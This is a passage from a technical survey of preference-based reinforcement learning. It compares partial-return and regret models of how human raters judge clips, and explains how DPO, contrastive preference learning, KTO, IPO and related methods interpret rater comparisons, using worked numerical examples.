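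In principle, random errors make it possible to infer the size of the prize under partial return, because their frequency depends on how far apart the two scores are. Under the logistic rule, a rater picks the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Few projects could collect enough answers to detect the difference, and Knox and colleagues object to relying on people to make errors in exactly the pattern the formula assumes. If the same rater judges by regret, they prefer the better action 62% of the time, which a few hundred answers would be enough to detect.

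Knox and colleagues also ran simulations with gambles, giving each model 3,000 comparisons it had generated itself. The regret model led to near-optimal policies in every grid. The partial return model failed in all ten grids where a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, with or without random errors. Where a win was worth 100 and a loss −1,000, it succeeded only with random errors.

The second situation involves no risk. If the same constant c is added to the reward of every step, two clips of n steps both gain nc, so every preference based on partial return stays the same. But whole routes differ in length, so the constant can change which route is best, just as a generous trainer's extra praise can. With c = 2, each step goes from −1 to +1 and the long route becomes the best one, but the learner could not detect this from comparisons between clips of equal length. Random errors don't help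 here, because the preference probabilities are identical with or without the constant.

If the rater compares steps by regret, adding a constant to every step's reward changes which first step they tend to prefer. With +1 per step, the first steps have regrets of 6, 4 and 0, and the rater picks the first step of the short route over that of the middle route 12% of the time, compared with 88% without the constant.

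The constant matters because it applies to each step. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study raters who compare whole runs, each with one overall score. Those scores are also known only up to a constant, but adding the same amount to every run's score doesn't change their order.

Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons do not determine the level of the reward, so they shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. In the three-route example, this shift would turn −1 per step into 0 and make the robot indifferent between the routes. It did less harm in their experiments because they had removed episodes of varying length. Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference when every policy collects it for the same length of time, as in the continuing tasks that Knox and Stone studied. Christiano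 and colleagues had removed those episodes for a different reason, because the moment an episode ends can reveal the task.

Knox and colleagues partly solve this problem for tasks that end. They set the reward after the end to zero and include pairs in which one clip finishes early. A constant c added to the reward at each step then adds 2c to a clip with two steps left to run but nothing to one that has already finished, so the constant no longer cancels. This assumes that raters place no value on the time after the task, which may be wrong if the robot could be doing something useful.

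Comparing single steps causes two further problems. Suppose a robot can finish in one step with a penalty of 3 or in two steps with a smaller penalty each. The two steps have a lower total penalty than the single step if each penalty is 1, but a higher total if each is 2. A rater who compares single steps by partial return and makes no errors prefers the step with the smaller penalty in both cases.

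The discount factor also has no effect under partial return. Suppose the first step of the long route came with a treat worth 3. A rater who cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) would want the robot to take the long route, while one who counts all steps equally (γ = 1) would still want the short one. Partial return predicts that both would prefer the step with the treat 95% of the time.

The proof for regret starts from the fact that a best action has zero regret and every other action has more. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly those made up of best actions. Unlimited comparisons reveal those clips, and from them every best policy, though not necessarily the rater's exact rewards. The proof assumes that the rater can recognise a best action on sight. A rater who can do that already knows the solution to the task, so we should expect their answers to contain more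 information about it.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test whether real raters behave this way. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination pays 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1.

People recruited online learned these amounts by driving the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The team designed the game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most squares. They removed 58 of the 143 people for failing a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep at least once. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

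The team first looked only at pairs in which the two clips' partial returns differed by the same amount of money. Preferences still tracked how much each clip had improved the van's prospects (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which partial return alone can't explain. They then compared how well each model predicted choices that were not used to fit it.

| Model | Average loss | Probability it gave the actual choice (geometric mean) |
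|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, each with its own weight | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, though neither predicts them well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since every answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. The team had also picked many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, which makes the two easier to tell apart, but the gap between them would probably be smaller on clips drawn at random. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the models.

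The last row of the table shows how much weight raters gave each quantity. With partial return scaled to a weight of 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. Those two weights would be 1 and −1 if raters judged by regret, and both would be 0 if they judged by partial return alone. So raters cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the money collected in it, but they adjusted for where it began only about half as much as regret would require.

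A van that starts next to its destination therefore gets some credit for its position. In the three-route example, the last step of the long route and the first step of the short one have the same partial return and the same regret. Under the fitted weights, people would still choose the last step of the long route about 57% of the time, only because it ends at the destination.

Better predictions are useful mainly if they lead to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each, and computed the best policy for it. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did so, although regret usually scored slightly higher. The three-weight model predicted choices best but led to no better policies than regret.

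Partial return did this well only because the team had collected extra data to help it. In the first round of 1,437 preferences, the two clips in a pair never finished at different times, so the data did not constrain the constant in the reward. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 and regret scored 0.999. Removing only the pairs with early finishes from the full data gave the same two scores. Because this failure comes from missing information about the constant, it is a practical problem even for a designer who doubts that people think in terms of regret.

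Raters in the study had learned the reward in dollars, which made it possible to compute each clip's regret, but in most real projects the rater's wishes are unknown. People who know the dollar values may also plan ahead more carefully than people asked which robot moves better. And because the van's moves involved no chance, the data can't be used to distinguish regret from change in expected return, or raters who like lucky outcomes from raters who judge decisions.

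Regret is also harder to compute than partial return, which only requires adding up the predicted rewards in the clip. Regret requires the value of the best policy, which changes each time the reward model does. Knox and colleagues approximated this value with a stored collection of policies. For each policy, they calculated in advance how much of each feature, such as brick or coins, it would encounter from every square. Multiplying these totals by a candidate set of reward weights gives the policy's value, and the highest value in the collection serves as the estimate of the optimum. The delivery game had six features and needed 70 reward functions to generate the collection. Camera images have no such short list of features. Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna and colleagues, avoids the calculation by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

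### Later evidence from raters

The closest thing to a replication comes from an overlapping team. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether instructions could steer raters towards one model or another in several experiments, each with an unsteered group. In one, the raters learned the delivery game and then compared the flights of a spaceship with different rewards. The choices of the ten unsteered raters matched regret more closely than the choices of ten raters trained to use partial return matched partial return. The result is striking for such small groups, although these raters too had learned the rewards beforehand.

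The same paper includes a version of the delivery game with chance, in which regret and change in expected return differ. Some squares are tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the van ends up. With ten people per group, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up shifted answers significantly towards regret, but not towards change in expected return, which was the intended effect. This is too little evidence to establish how people treat luck without prompting.

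Evidence from outside this group is thinner. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, asked five volunteers to compare clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. The paper gives an example of a kind of pair in which most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, and attributes this to behaviour that scores well but looks clumsy or indirect. Regret would penalise an indirect path. But clumsiness may be something the volunteers disliked and the reward function left out, in which case they could have been adding up rewards of their own.

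### Other scores a rater might use

Some researchers keep the sum but let its terms depend on the rest of the clip. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues (2023), which gives each step an importance weight:

score = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

A rater who watches a minute of driving may judge it almost entirely on one near miss, which a plain sum of the rewards at each step cannot represent. The Preference Transformer weights the steps and also makes the reward non-Markovian, meaning that a step's reward can depend on earlier steps. A later model by Verma and Metcalf takes its weights from a network that predicts how the environment changes.

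This flexibility allows a closer fit to people's choices but doesn't show what those choices mean. A large weight on the step at the fork could reflect the penalty for taking it, its consequences or the quality of the decision. Standard reinforcement learning also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, so a learner needs some way of keeping track of the past to maximise a non-Markovian reward.

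Two papers from 2026 accept that raters look ahead and question what they see there. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a rater may not know the best policy and so can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. They assume instead that the rater expects the learner to carry on as it has been doing. With no discounting, their score is

score = partial return before the last step + Q^π(last state, last action)

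where π is the policy that produced the clip. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to chains of reasoning. They measure regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), the gap between the best possible result and what the policy that wrote the text, μ, would go on to achieve. In their version the values also include a penalty for straying from a reference model.

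The models can score clips very differently when the learner has bad habits. Suppose a robot nearly always takes the long route, and a rater compares two one-step clips of it. In clip A, it walks up to the fork. In clip B, it is already at the fork and, for once, steps into the middle route. If we leave out the penalty, the scores are roughly as follows.

| Model | Clip A (up to the fork) | Clip B (into the middle route) | Chance of choosing A |
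|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Regret against best play throughout | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Expected return if the robot keeps its habits (Assmus and colleagues) | −10 | −5 | 1% |
| Regret if the robot keeps its habits (Kim and colleagues) | 6 | 2 | 2% |

Knox and colleagues' model predicts that the rater will prefer clip A because walking up to the fork was the right thing to do. The two newer models predict a preference for clip B because the robot in clip A is about to go the long way round. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return is even more general and doesn't assume that the rater knows the best policy or how the environment works.

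The objection that raters may not know the best policy has some force, but the delivery study weakens it. The best route in that game was hard to find, and regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Perhaps raters need only a rough sense of whether a move helped.

Kim and colleagues make a stronger point about automatic labels, where the score is known to be an estimate of Q^μ rather than partial return. To avoid paying people, many projects now rate a step of mathematical reasoning by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Developers often treat the result as a reward for that step, but it also depends on how the model would continue.

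For evidence about human raters, Kim and colleagues rely on older psychological research showing that people imagine how events will unfold and compare them with alternatives. This supports the idea that raters look ahead, but it doesn't show whether they picture the best continuation or the likely one. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with a virtual dog suggests that raters do keep a learner's habits in mind. However, they rated the dog's next step higher when it had a history of bad trips, whereas raters who expected the bad habits to continue should have rated it lower.

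## Comparisons in direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods

Reward modelling fits a score to people's choices and then trains a policy to maximise it. DPO merges these two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, where a rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The rater's task is the same as in reward modelling, but DPO computes the score from the policy's probabilities.

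### From a reward to a policy

Let x be the prompt and y a whole response. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good responses. RLHF then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − κ KL(π, π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the responses that π writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The weight κ sets how heavy the penalty is. (Most papers write β for it, but it is a different quantity from the β in the logistic choice rule.)

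This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

The best policy starts from the reference probabilities and makes each response more or less likely according to its reward. Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot's reference policy picks each route a third of the time, and the reward of a trip is its return. With κ = 1, the best policy takes the short route 88% of the time, the middle one 12% and the long one 0.2%. With κ = 2, it stays closer to the reference, at about 71%, 26% and 4%.

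With three routes, Z is easy to compute. For a language model it is a sum over every possible response, which is far too large. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = κ log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. The logistic choice rule uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the implicit reward, ŝ(y) = κ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and the loss is

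loss = −Σ log logistic(ŝ(chosen) − ŝ(rejected))

This is the loss that trains a reward model, with ŝ in place of the network's score.

### One pair in numbers

A rater watches a short trip and a middle trip and picks the short one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both trips have an implicit reward of 0. The predicted chance that the rater picks the short trip is therefore 50%, and the loss is 0.69.

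Suppose that after a few updates, the robot takes the short route with probability 50% and each of the others with probability 25%. With κ = 1, the short trip now scores log(0.5 / 0.333) = 0.41 and the middle one scores log(0.25 / 0.333) = −0.29. The difference is 0.69, which gives a predicted chance of 67% that the short trip is preferred to the middle one, and a loss of 0.41.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong choice, which is one half at the start and one third after the shift. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model can degenerate without this weighting.

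With κ = 0.1, the same shift produces a lead of 0.07 and a predicted chance of 52%. To predict an 88% preference, the policy would have to multiply the odds of short against middle by e²⁰ (about 485 million) instead of e² (about 7.4). The designer's choice of κ therefore strongly affects how far one comparison should move the policy.

DPO, like reward modelling for chatbots, assumes that when two whole responses to the same prompt are compared, the one with the higher hidden reward is more likely to win. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward that fits the logistic rule has an equivalent of the form ŝ, so writing the reward this way loses no generality. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and equivalent rewards lead to the same choices and the same best policy. The unknown constant that caused problems in the delivery game applies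 only once to each response here, so it cancels when two responses are compared.

DPO performed as well as or better than reinforcement learning with a reward model in tests on summaries, single-turn dialogue and the sentiment of film reviews, with models of up to six billion parameters.

### The same method, token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again in this form. If V* includes the KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

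κ log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage. A language model's raw scores for each possible next token, before conversion to probabilities, serve as the action values Q*.

When the advantages are summed over a whole response, each intermediate V* is added once and subtracted once, so only the values at the start and end remain. The end value is zero, and two responses to the same prompt have the same start value, so summed advantages and summed rewards predict the same choices. The three routes show how differently advantages and rewards can be distributed over the steps (κ = 1, with a uniform reference policy).

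| | Short route | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of every step | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Implicit reward of the step at the fork | 0.97 | −1.03 | −5.03 |
| Implicit reward of each later step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward | −3 | −5 | −9 |
| Total implicit reward | 0.97 | −1.03 | −5.03 |

The totals differ by 3.97 in every column, so they give the same preferences. But the implicit reward is nonzero only at the step where the robot had a choice. So a designer who reads DPO's numbers step by step is reading advantages, even if the raters were adding up rewards.

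Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the implicit reward could locate errors within a summary, using a model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became 250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at these two false details, although the training data compared only whole summaries. The result is striking, but it rests on a handful of examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

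The token-level account also explains why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. The average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference policy equals −κ KL(π_ref, π), which becomes negative once the policy differs from the reference. In the table, this average is −1.7 for a robot that chooses evenly. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, so the average implicit reward of those responses has to fall. A negative implicit reward therefore does not mean that the raters disliked a response.

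### Contrastive preference learning: starting from regret

Clips of a robot often start in different states and stop before the task ends, so the values of their start and end states don't cancel when the clips are compared. The designer then has to choose between rewards and advantages. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) choose advantages, assuming that raters compare clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed.

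Their derivation replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for keeping the policy random, again with weight κ. The best policy under that bonus satisfies

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a)/κ), so A*(s, a) = κ log π*(a | s)

The log-probability of an action is its optimal advantage, up to the factor κ. With κ = 1, the three steps at the fork have log-probabilities of −0.13, −2.13 and −6.13, close to the optimal advantages of 0, −2 and −6 without the bonus. Putting log-probabilities into the regret model gives

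loss = −Σ log logistic(Σ γᵗκ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the chosen clip − the same sum over the rejected clip)

Training doesn't require a reward model, a value function or reinforcement learning. The log-probabilities also can't be off by an unknown constant, because adding a constant to all of them would make the probabilities sum to something other than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that training on unlimited comparisons from a rater whose choices follow the regret model leads to the best policy. They also prove that DPO is the special case of their method in which each clip is a single step and both clips start in the same state.

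Comparisons that leave out an action don't limit how often a policy takes it. If raters only ever compare the short route with the middle one and choose the short one 88% of the time, a policy that sends the robot down the short, middle and long routes 88%, 12% and 0% of the time fits their answers perfectly. A policy of 8.8%, 1.2% and 90% fits equally well, because the ratio between the first two is the same. Hejna and colleagues address this by giving the rejected clip slightly less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay with actions in the data.

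Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The main baseline learned a reward from the comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the learner received exact measurements, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. When the learner received camera images instead, the two methods performed about equally, but contrastive preference learning trained 1.6 times faster with less than a quarter of the parameters.

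However, a program produced those comparisons by computing regret, so the results show how the method performs when the assumption holds. Hejna and colleagues also tested it on four small sets of real human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 choices each. Their method scored higher than the rival on three sets, by 109 to 89 in the clearest case, and lower on the fourth, by 48 to 72. They suspect that the choices in the fourth set did not follow regret, because one person had made them using rules planned in advance. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much the method depends on how the rater decides. The method also requires the rater's discount factor, which a person would find hard to state.

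### Who carries on after the clip

The optimal advantage of an action assumes perfect play afterward. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that most clips come from policies that play badly. Suppose a good driver and a poor driver both turn left at a junction, and only the good one arrives. If the data do not record who was driving, a learner that assumes a single perfect driver has to attribute the difference to chance, and so learns an inaccurate model of the road.

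Their remedy is to label each clip with the policy that produced it, μ, and to score each step by

Q^μ(s, a) − V*(s) = κ[log π*(a | s) − D(s, a)]

D is the expected KL divergence between μ and the best policy, summed over the remaining steps. Suppose a robot that always chooses the long route is walking up to the fork. This step has a log-probability of 0 because it involves no choice. But at the fork the robot will take a route that the best policy takes only 0.2% of the time, so D is 6.13 when κ = 1. The step therefore scores −6.13, compared with 0 in contrastive preference learning.

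The rater must therefore know both what the best policy would achieve and how the learner shown on the screen will continue behaving. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements on simulated robot-arm tasks, both with data from one policy and with data from a mixture of policies.

The SP3O method of Assmus and colleagues assumes less about the rater, only that the rater can forecast, with some error, how well the learner will do after the clip. SP3O also uses the strength of a preference. If 40 of 50 raters pick the first clip, SP3O takes the difference in expected return to be log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and adjusts the policy in proportion to that difference.

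Under this assumption, the best clip length should increase with the amount of footage that raters can watch. The rating of a one-step clip depends almost entirely on the rater's forecast. A longer clip shows more of what happened, so the forecast covers only later, more heavily discounted steps, but raters can judge fewer clips in the same time. Simulations with a running robot showed the predicted increase.

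On three simulated robots, at least one of the clip lengths that Assmus and colleagues tried beat DPO and two other methods when runs were longest. However, the program gave the simulated raters the reward that the learner went on to earn, so they did not really forecast it. In a second test, which aimed to make a language model's output less toxic, SP3O compared single sentences instead of whole passages. It beat DPO and matched the third method, and its advantage grew with longer passages. The judge was a program that scored each sentence by itself, so the test supports comparing short pieces but provides little evidence about whether raters look ahead.

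RePO, Kim and colleagues' framework, adapts Cho and colleagues' score to language models by replacing log π* with log(π*/π_ref). It makes the same assumption about what the rater knows. The method needs the probability that the original model gave each token. A simpler version omits these probabilities and treats each text as the only one its author could have written.

The table shows results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the first two tests, another language model judges the model's chat responses, and the other two count correct answers to mathematics problems.

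| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (wins, adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard (wins) | GSM8K (correct) | MATH (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9% | 23.4% | 77.3% | 53.4% |
| IPO | 24.5% | 21.9% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
| KTO | 34.7% | 30.4% | 79.7% | 54.4% |
| RePO | 36.6% | 27.1% | 80.5% | 54.5% |

RePO beat DPO on all four benchmarks. It performed about as well as KTO, which makes completely different assumptions about the rater, and with a larger model KTO did better on Arena-Hard and MATH. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence for any particular interpretation of what a rating means. The link to human raters is weaker still because the chat comparisons were synthetic and each mathematics pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution.

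One experiment tests the reading more directly. Kim and colleagues cut off the ends of correct solutions and trained the model to prefer the complete versions. On GSM8K, 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7% and left RePO's almost unchanged, at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already ranks an unfinished solution below a finished one, as a person would, while DPO needs examples to do so.

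### KTO: single verdicts

Chatbot users usually rate a single response with a thumbs up or thumbs down and rarely compare two. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method designed to learn from these ratings. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

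KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward ŝ and gives each response a value:

value of a "good" response = w₊ logistic(ŝ(y) − z)

value of a "bad" response = w₋ logistic(z − ŝ(y))

KTO training raises the average value. The reference point z is κ KL(π, π_ref), which is also the average implicit reward of the current policy's responses. So ŝ(y) − z is a response's advantage over the policy's current average. COACH interprets a human rating as this kind of advantage, but in KTO a "good" label always pushes a response's probability up, even if the response is now below average, and the distance from z only determines how strongly.

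The S-curve is steepest at the reference point z, so a "good" label on a response whose score is 6 below z has about a hundredth of the effect it would have at z. KTO therefore mostly ignores labels that strongly conflict with what the policy has learned, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the policy gets most wrong. KTO should cope better with accidental ratings, but worse when a rater is right about something that is very unlikely under the model.

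The weights w₊ and w₋ can express loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs down should count for more than a thumbs up, but it lists default weights of 1 for both. With those settings, KTO has no loss aversion. It still keeps the reference point from prospect theory and the shape of the curve, which *Step-KTO* (2025) describes as risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses.

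KTO also differs from the other methods in that, strictly speaking, it has no feedback model. It maximises the value of responses without specifying how likely a rater is to press "good", given what the rater wants. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs in their experiments, but they conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

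### IPO: win rates without scores

Suppose every rater prefers response A to response B. Under the logistic rule, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in score. DPO therefore keeps pushing B's probability towards zero, whatever the value of κ, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy stops working. This happens easily with a small data set, because a pair with only one judgment always counts as unanimous.

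Azar and colleagues responded with identity preference optimization (IPO). *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the general objective behind it:

average of Ψ(P(y beats a rival response)) − κ KL(π, π_ref)

Ψ is any function that does not fall as the chance of winning rises. If Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the objective leads back to RLHF and DPO. IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the policy simply tries to win often. A comparison then reports who won, and no hidden score stands behind it. The resulting loss for each pair is

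(log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2κ))²

It stops training on a pair once the lead reaches a fixed target of 1/(2κ). The table compares the two methods at κ = 1, assuming that A and B are the only responses and that the reference policy assigns equal probability to them.

| Raters who choose A | Odds of A against B under DPO | Odds under IPO |
|---|---|---|
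| 75% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.6 |
| 100% | No limit | 1.6 |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in a small artificial test and IPO did not. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can fit its fixed target perfectly on a pair and still rank the pair wrongly. With κ = 0.1, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 148. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the rejected response is still about 7 times as likely after training reaches the target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. The individual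 probabilities can still drift, as they can in contrastive preference learning.

The survey calls IPO "preference model free", which is true in that IPO assumes no particular curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities. IPO still doesn't specify what the rater was comparing. Raters who judge an unfinished clip by its rewards will produce different win rates from raters who judge it by its prospects, and IPO will train a model to win by whichever standard the raters used.

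### Why single replies hide the differences

In single-turn chat, the rater compares two complete replies to one prompt, and no random event intervenes while the model writes. Partial return, regret and change in expected return therefore rank the replies the same way, as they do for whole trips from the fork to the door. SP3O's score also gives the same ranking, because nothing remains to forecast once a reply is complete. A developer can therefore train the same chatbot under any of these assumptions about the rater.

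The scores of Cho and Kim and their colleagues are a partial exception, because they count a late mistake against the earlier steps as well. Suppose a robot that habitually takes the middle route walks three steps up to the fork and takes the middle route again. It has made one mistake, worth 2, but it was already heading for that mistake at each of the three earlier steps, so the mistake is counted four times and the sum over the clip is 8. The version that Kim and colleagues use in practice averages over the remaining tokens, which reduces the effect.

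An agent that searches the web, runs code or talks with a user over many turns can break the conditions, because a rater may see only part of a long run, or two parts that begin at different points. If a developer applies DPO's loss to such clips, the values of the start and end states no longer cancel, and the loss treats the rater's choices as judgements of advantage. In the fork example, a robot trained on one-step clips then learns to take the short route if raters judge by advantage, but learns nothing if they count only the reward inside each clip.

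Comparing complete runs from the same starting point solves that problem, but chance can still affect which run a user prefers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest training web-browsing agents with DPO on whole runs, using the user's judgment of the final answer. Suppose two runs send the same search query, and one happens to get an outdated page. DPO scores only the agent's choices, so it scores the two runs equally at that point. A user who sees only the answers will prefer the run that got the current page, and training will then reinforce whatever the agent did next in that run. Hejna and colleagues raised a related problem in 2023, that treating each reply in a conversation as a separate decision ignores the turns that follow. They knew of no data set in which people had compared multi-step dialogues.

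## What raters believe and what they think they are asked

A rater who compares two unfinished clips has to guess how each one would have continued. The regret model assumes the guess is right, but people often want a machine's help because they don't know how the world works or what the best policy would do next.

### Mistaken beliefs about the world

As in inverse reinforcement learning, a learner can mistake a rater's wrong belief for a different goal. Suppose the rater wants the robot to reach the door soon but wrongly believes that the middle route takes only 2 steps, and so tends to prefer the first step of that route to the first step of the short one. A learner that knows the corridors and assumes that preferences reflect regret might start with equal probabilities that the rater is in a hurry (−1 per step) and that the rater wants the robot to take its time (+1 per step). One such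 choice raises the probability that the rater wants the robot to take its time to 88%.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that allows for such mistakes:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

Here V(end) is the rater's own, possibly wrong, estimate of the reward still to come after the clip. The mistaken rater scores the step into the short route at −1 − 2 = −3 and the step into the middle route at −1 − 1 = −2, and so picks the middle route 73% of the time. From the choices, the learner fits a reward function r for what the rater wants and a value function V for what the rater expects.

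The two can come apart because V enters only once, at the end of the clip. If both clips end in the same state, it cancels. When the same rater compares whole trips, both end at the door, and the short one wins 88% of the time. The learner can then put the odd preference between first steps down to a wrong expectation. (A real rater who watched the whole middle trip would probably notice its length and change their mind. The model keeps beliefs fixed, and Marklund and Van Roy suggest belief updating as an extension.)

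They prove a general version of this under three assumptions. First, some reward function describes the rater's preferences between complete, endless futures. Second, the rater imagines some continuation for every clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first followed by its imagined future to the second followed by its own. Third, the rater believes that no clip permanently affects the far future. Then some pair of r and V accounts for all the rater's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, r ranks complete futures as the rater would. This holds even if the imagined continuation is entirely wrong, because it affects V but changes r only by a constant, which doesn't alter how r ranks endless futures.

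Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed it could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from either rater's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Pairs of clips that ended on the same square sped up the learning.

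The table gives their answers on whether a learner with unlimited comparisons would find a reward that matches the rater's goals. In the two rows on regret, they assume the learner knows how the world works.

| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
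| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, partly because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. It still fails when a rater judges by regret and has wrong beliefs, because the score of every step then combines the rater's goals with their mistaken beliefs.

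All of this comes from proofs and simulations. The delivery study comes closest to a test on people, and it gives partial support. Its raters weighted a clip's end state about as much as bootstrapped return predicts, but they also gave some weight to the start state, which bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy note that a term for the start state would be easy to add.

### Beliefs about the learner

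A rater who knows the environment perfectly can still misjudge how capable the trained agent will be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver. If the rater prefers it because they assume the trained car will drive perfectly, but the car turns out to be a mediocre driver, training on that preference may send it off the cliff.

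Their belief-based model keeps the regret model's formula but replaces the optimal advantage with Aᵇ, the advantage under the policy the rater expects the learner to have after training. It is the same as the regret model when the rater expects an optimal policy. If the rater expects the learner not to change, Aᵇ is the advantage over current behaviour that COACH assumes.

Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief as the one that leads to the best trained policy, given the pairs of clips the rater has to label. With unlimited, error-free comparisons and a learner capable of any policy, the rater should assume perfect play. If the learner has imprecise motors or too small a network, the rater should judge by the best that this learner can achieve.

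They also bound the cost of a wrong belief. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, relative to the ideal belief, then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1 − γ)

The proof assumes single-step clips, choices without random error, a separate table entry for every state, and a trained policy that satisfies every preference. When the rater makes several errors, the largest one replaces δ.

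The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, a rater who overrates the middle route by 2 thinks it is worth −2.1 instead of −4.1, and so prefers it to the short route, which is worth −2.7. The robot loses about 1.4 per trip, but the bound allows a loss of 20, as if the robot could repeat the mistake at every step forever. A tighter version weights each error by how often the trained learner visits the state where it occurs. The robot is at the fork only once, at the start, so this version limits the loss to 2.

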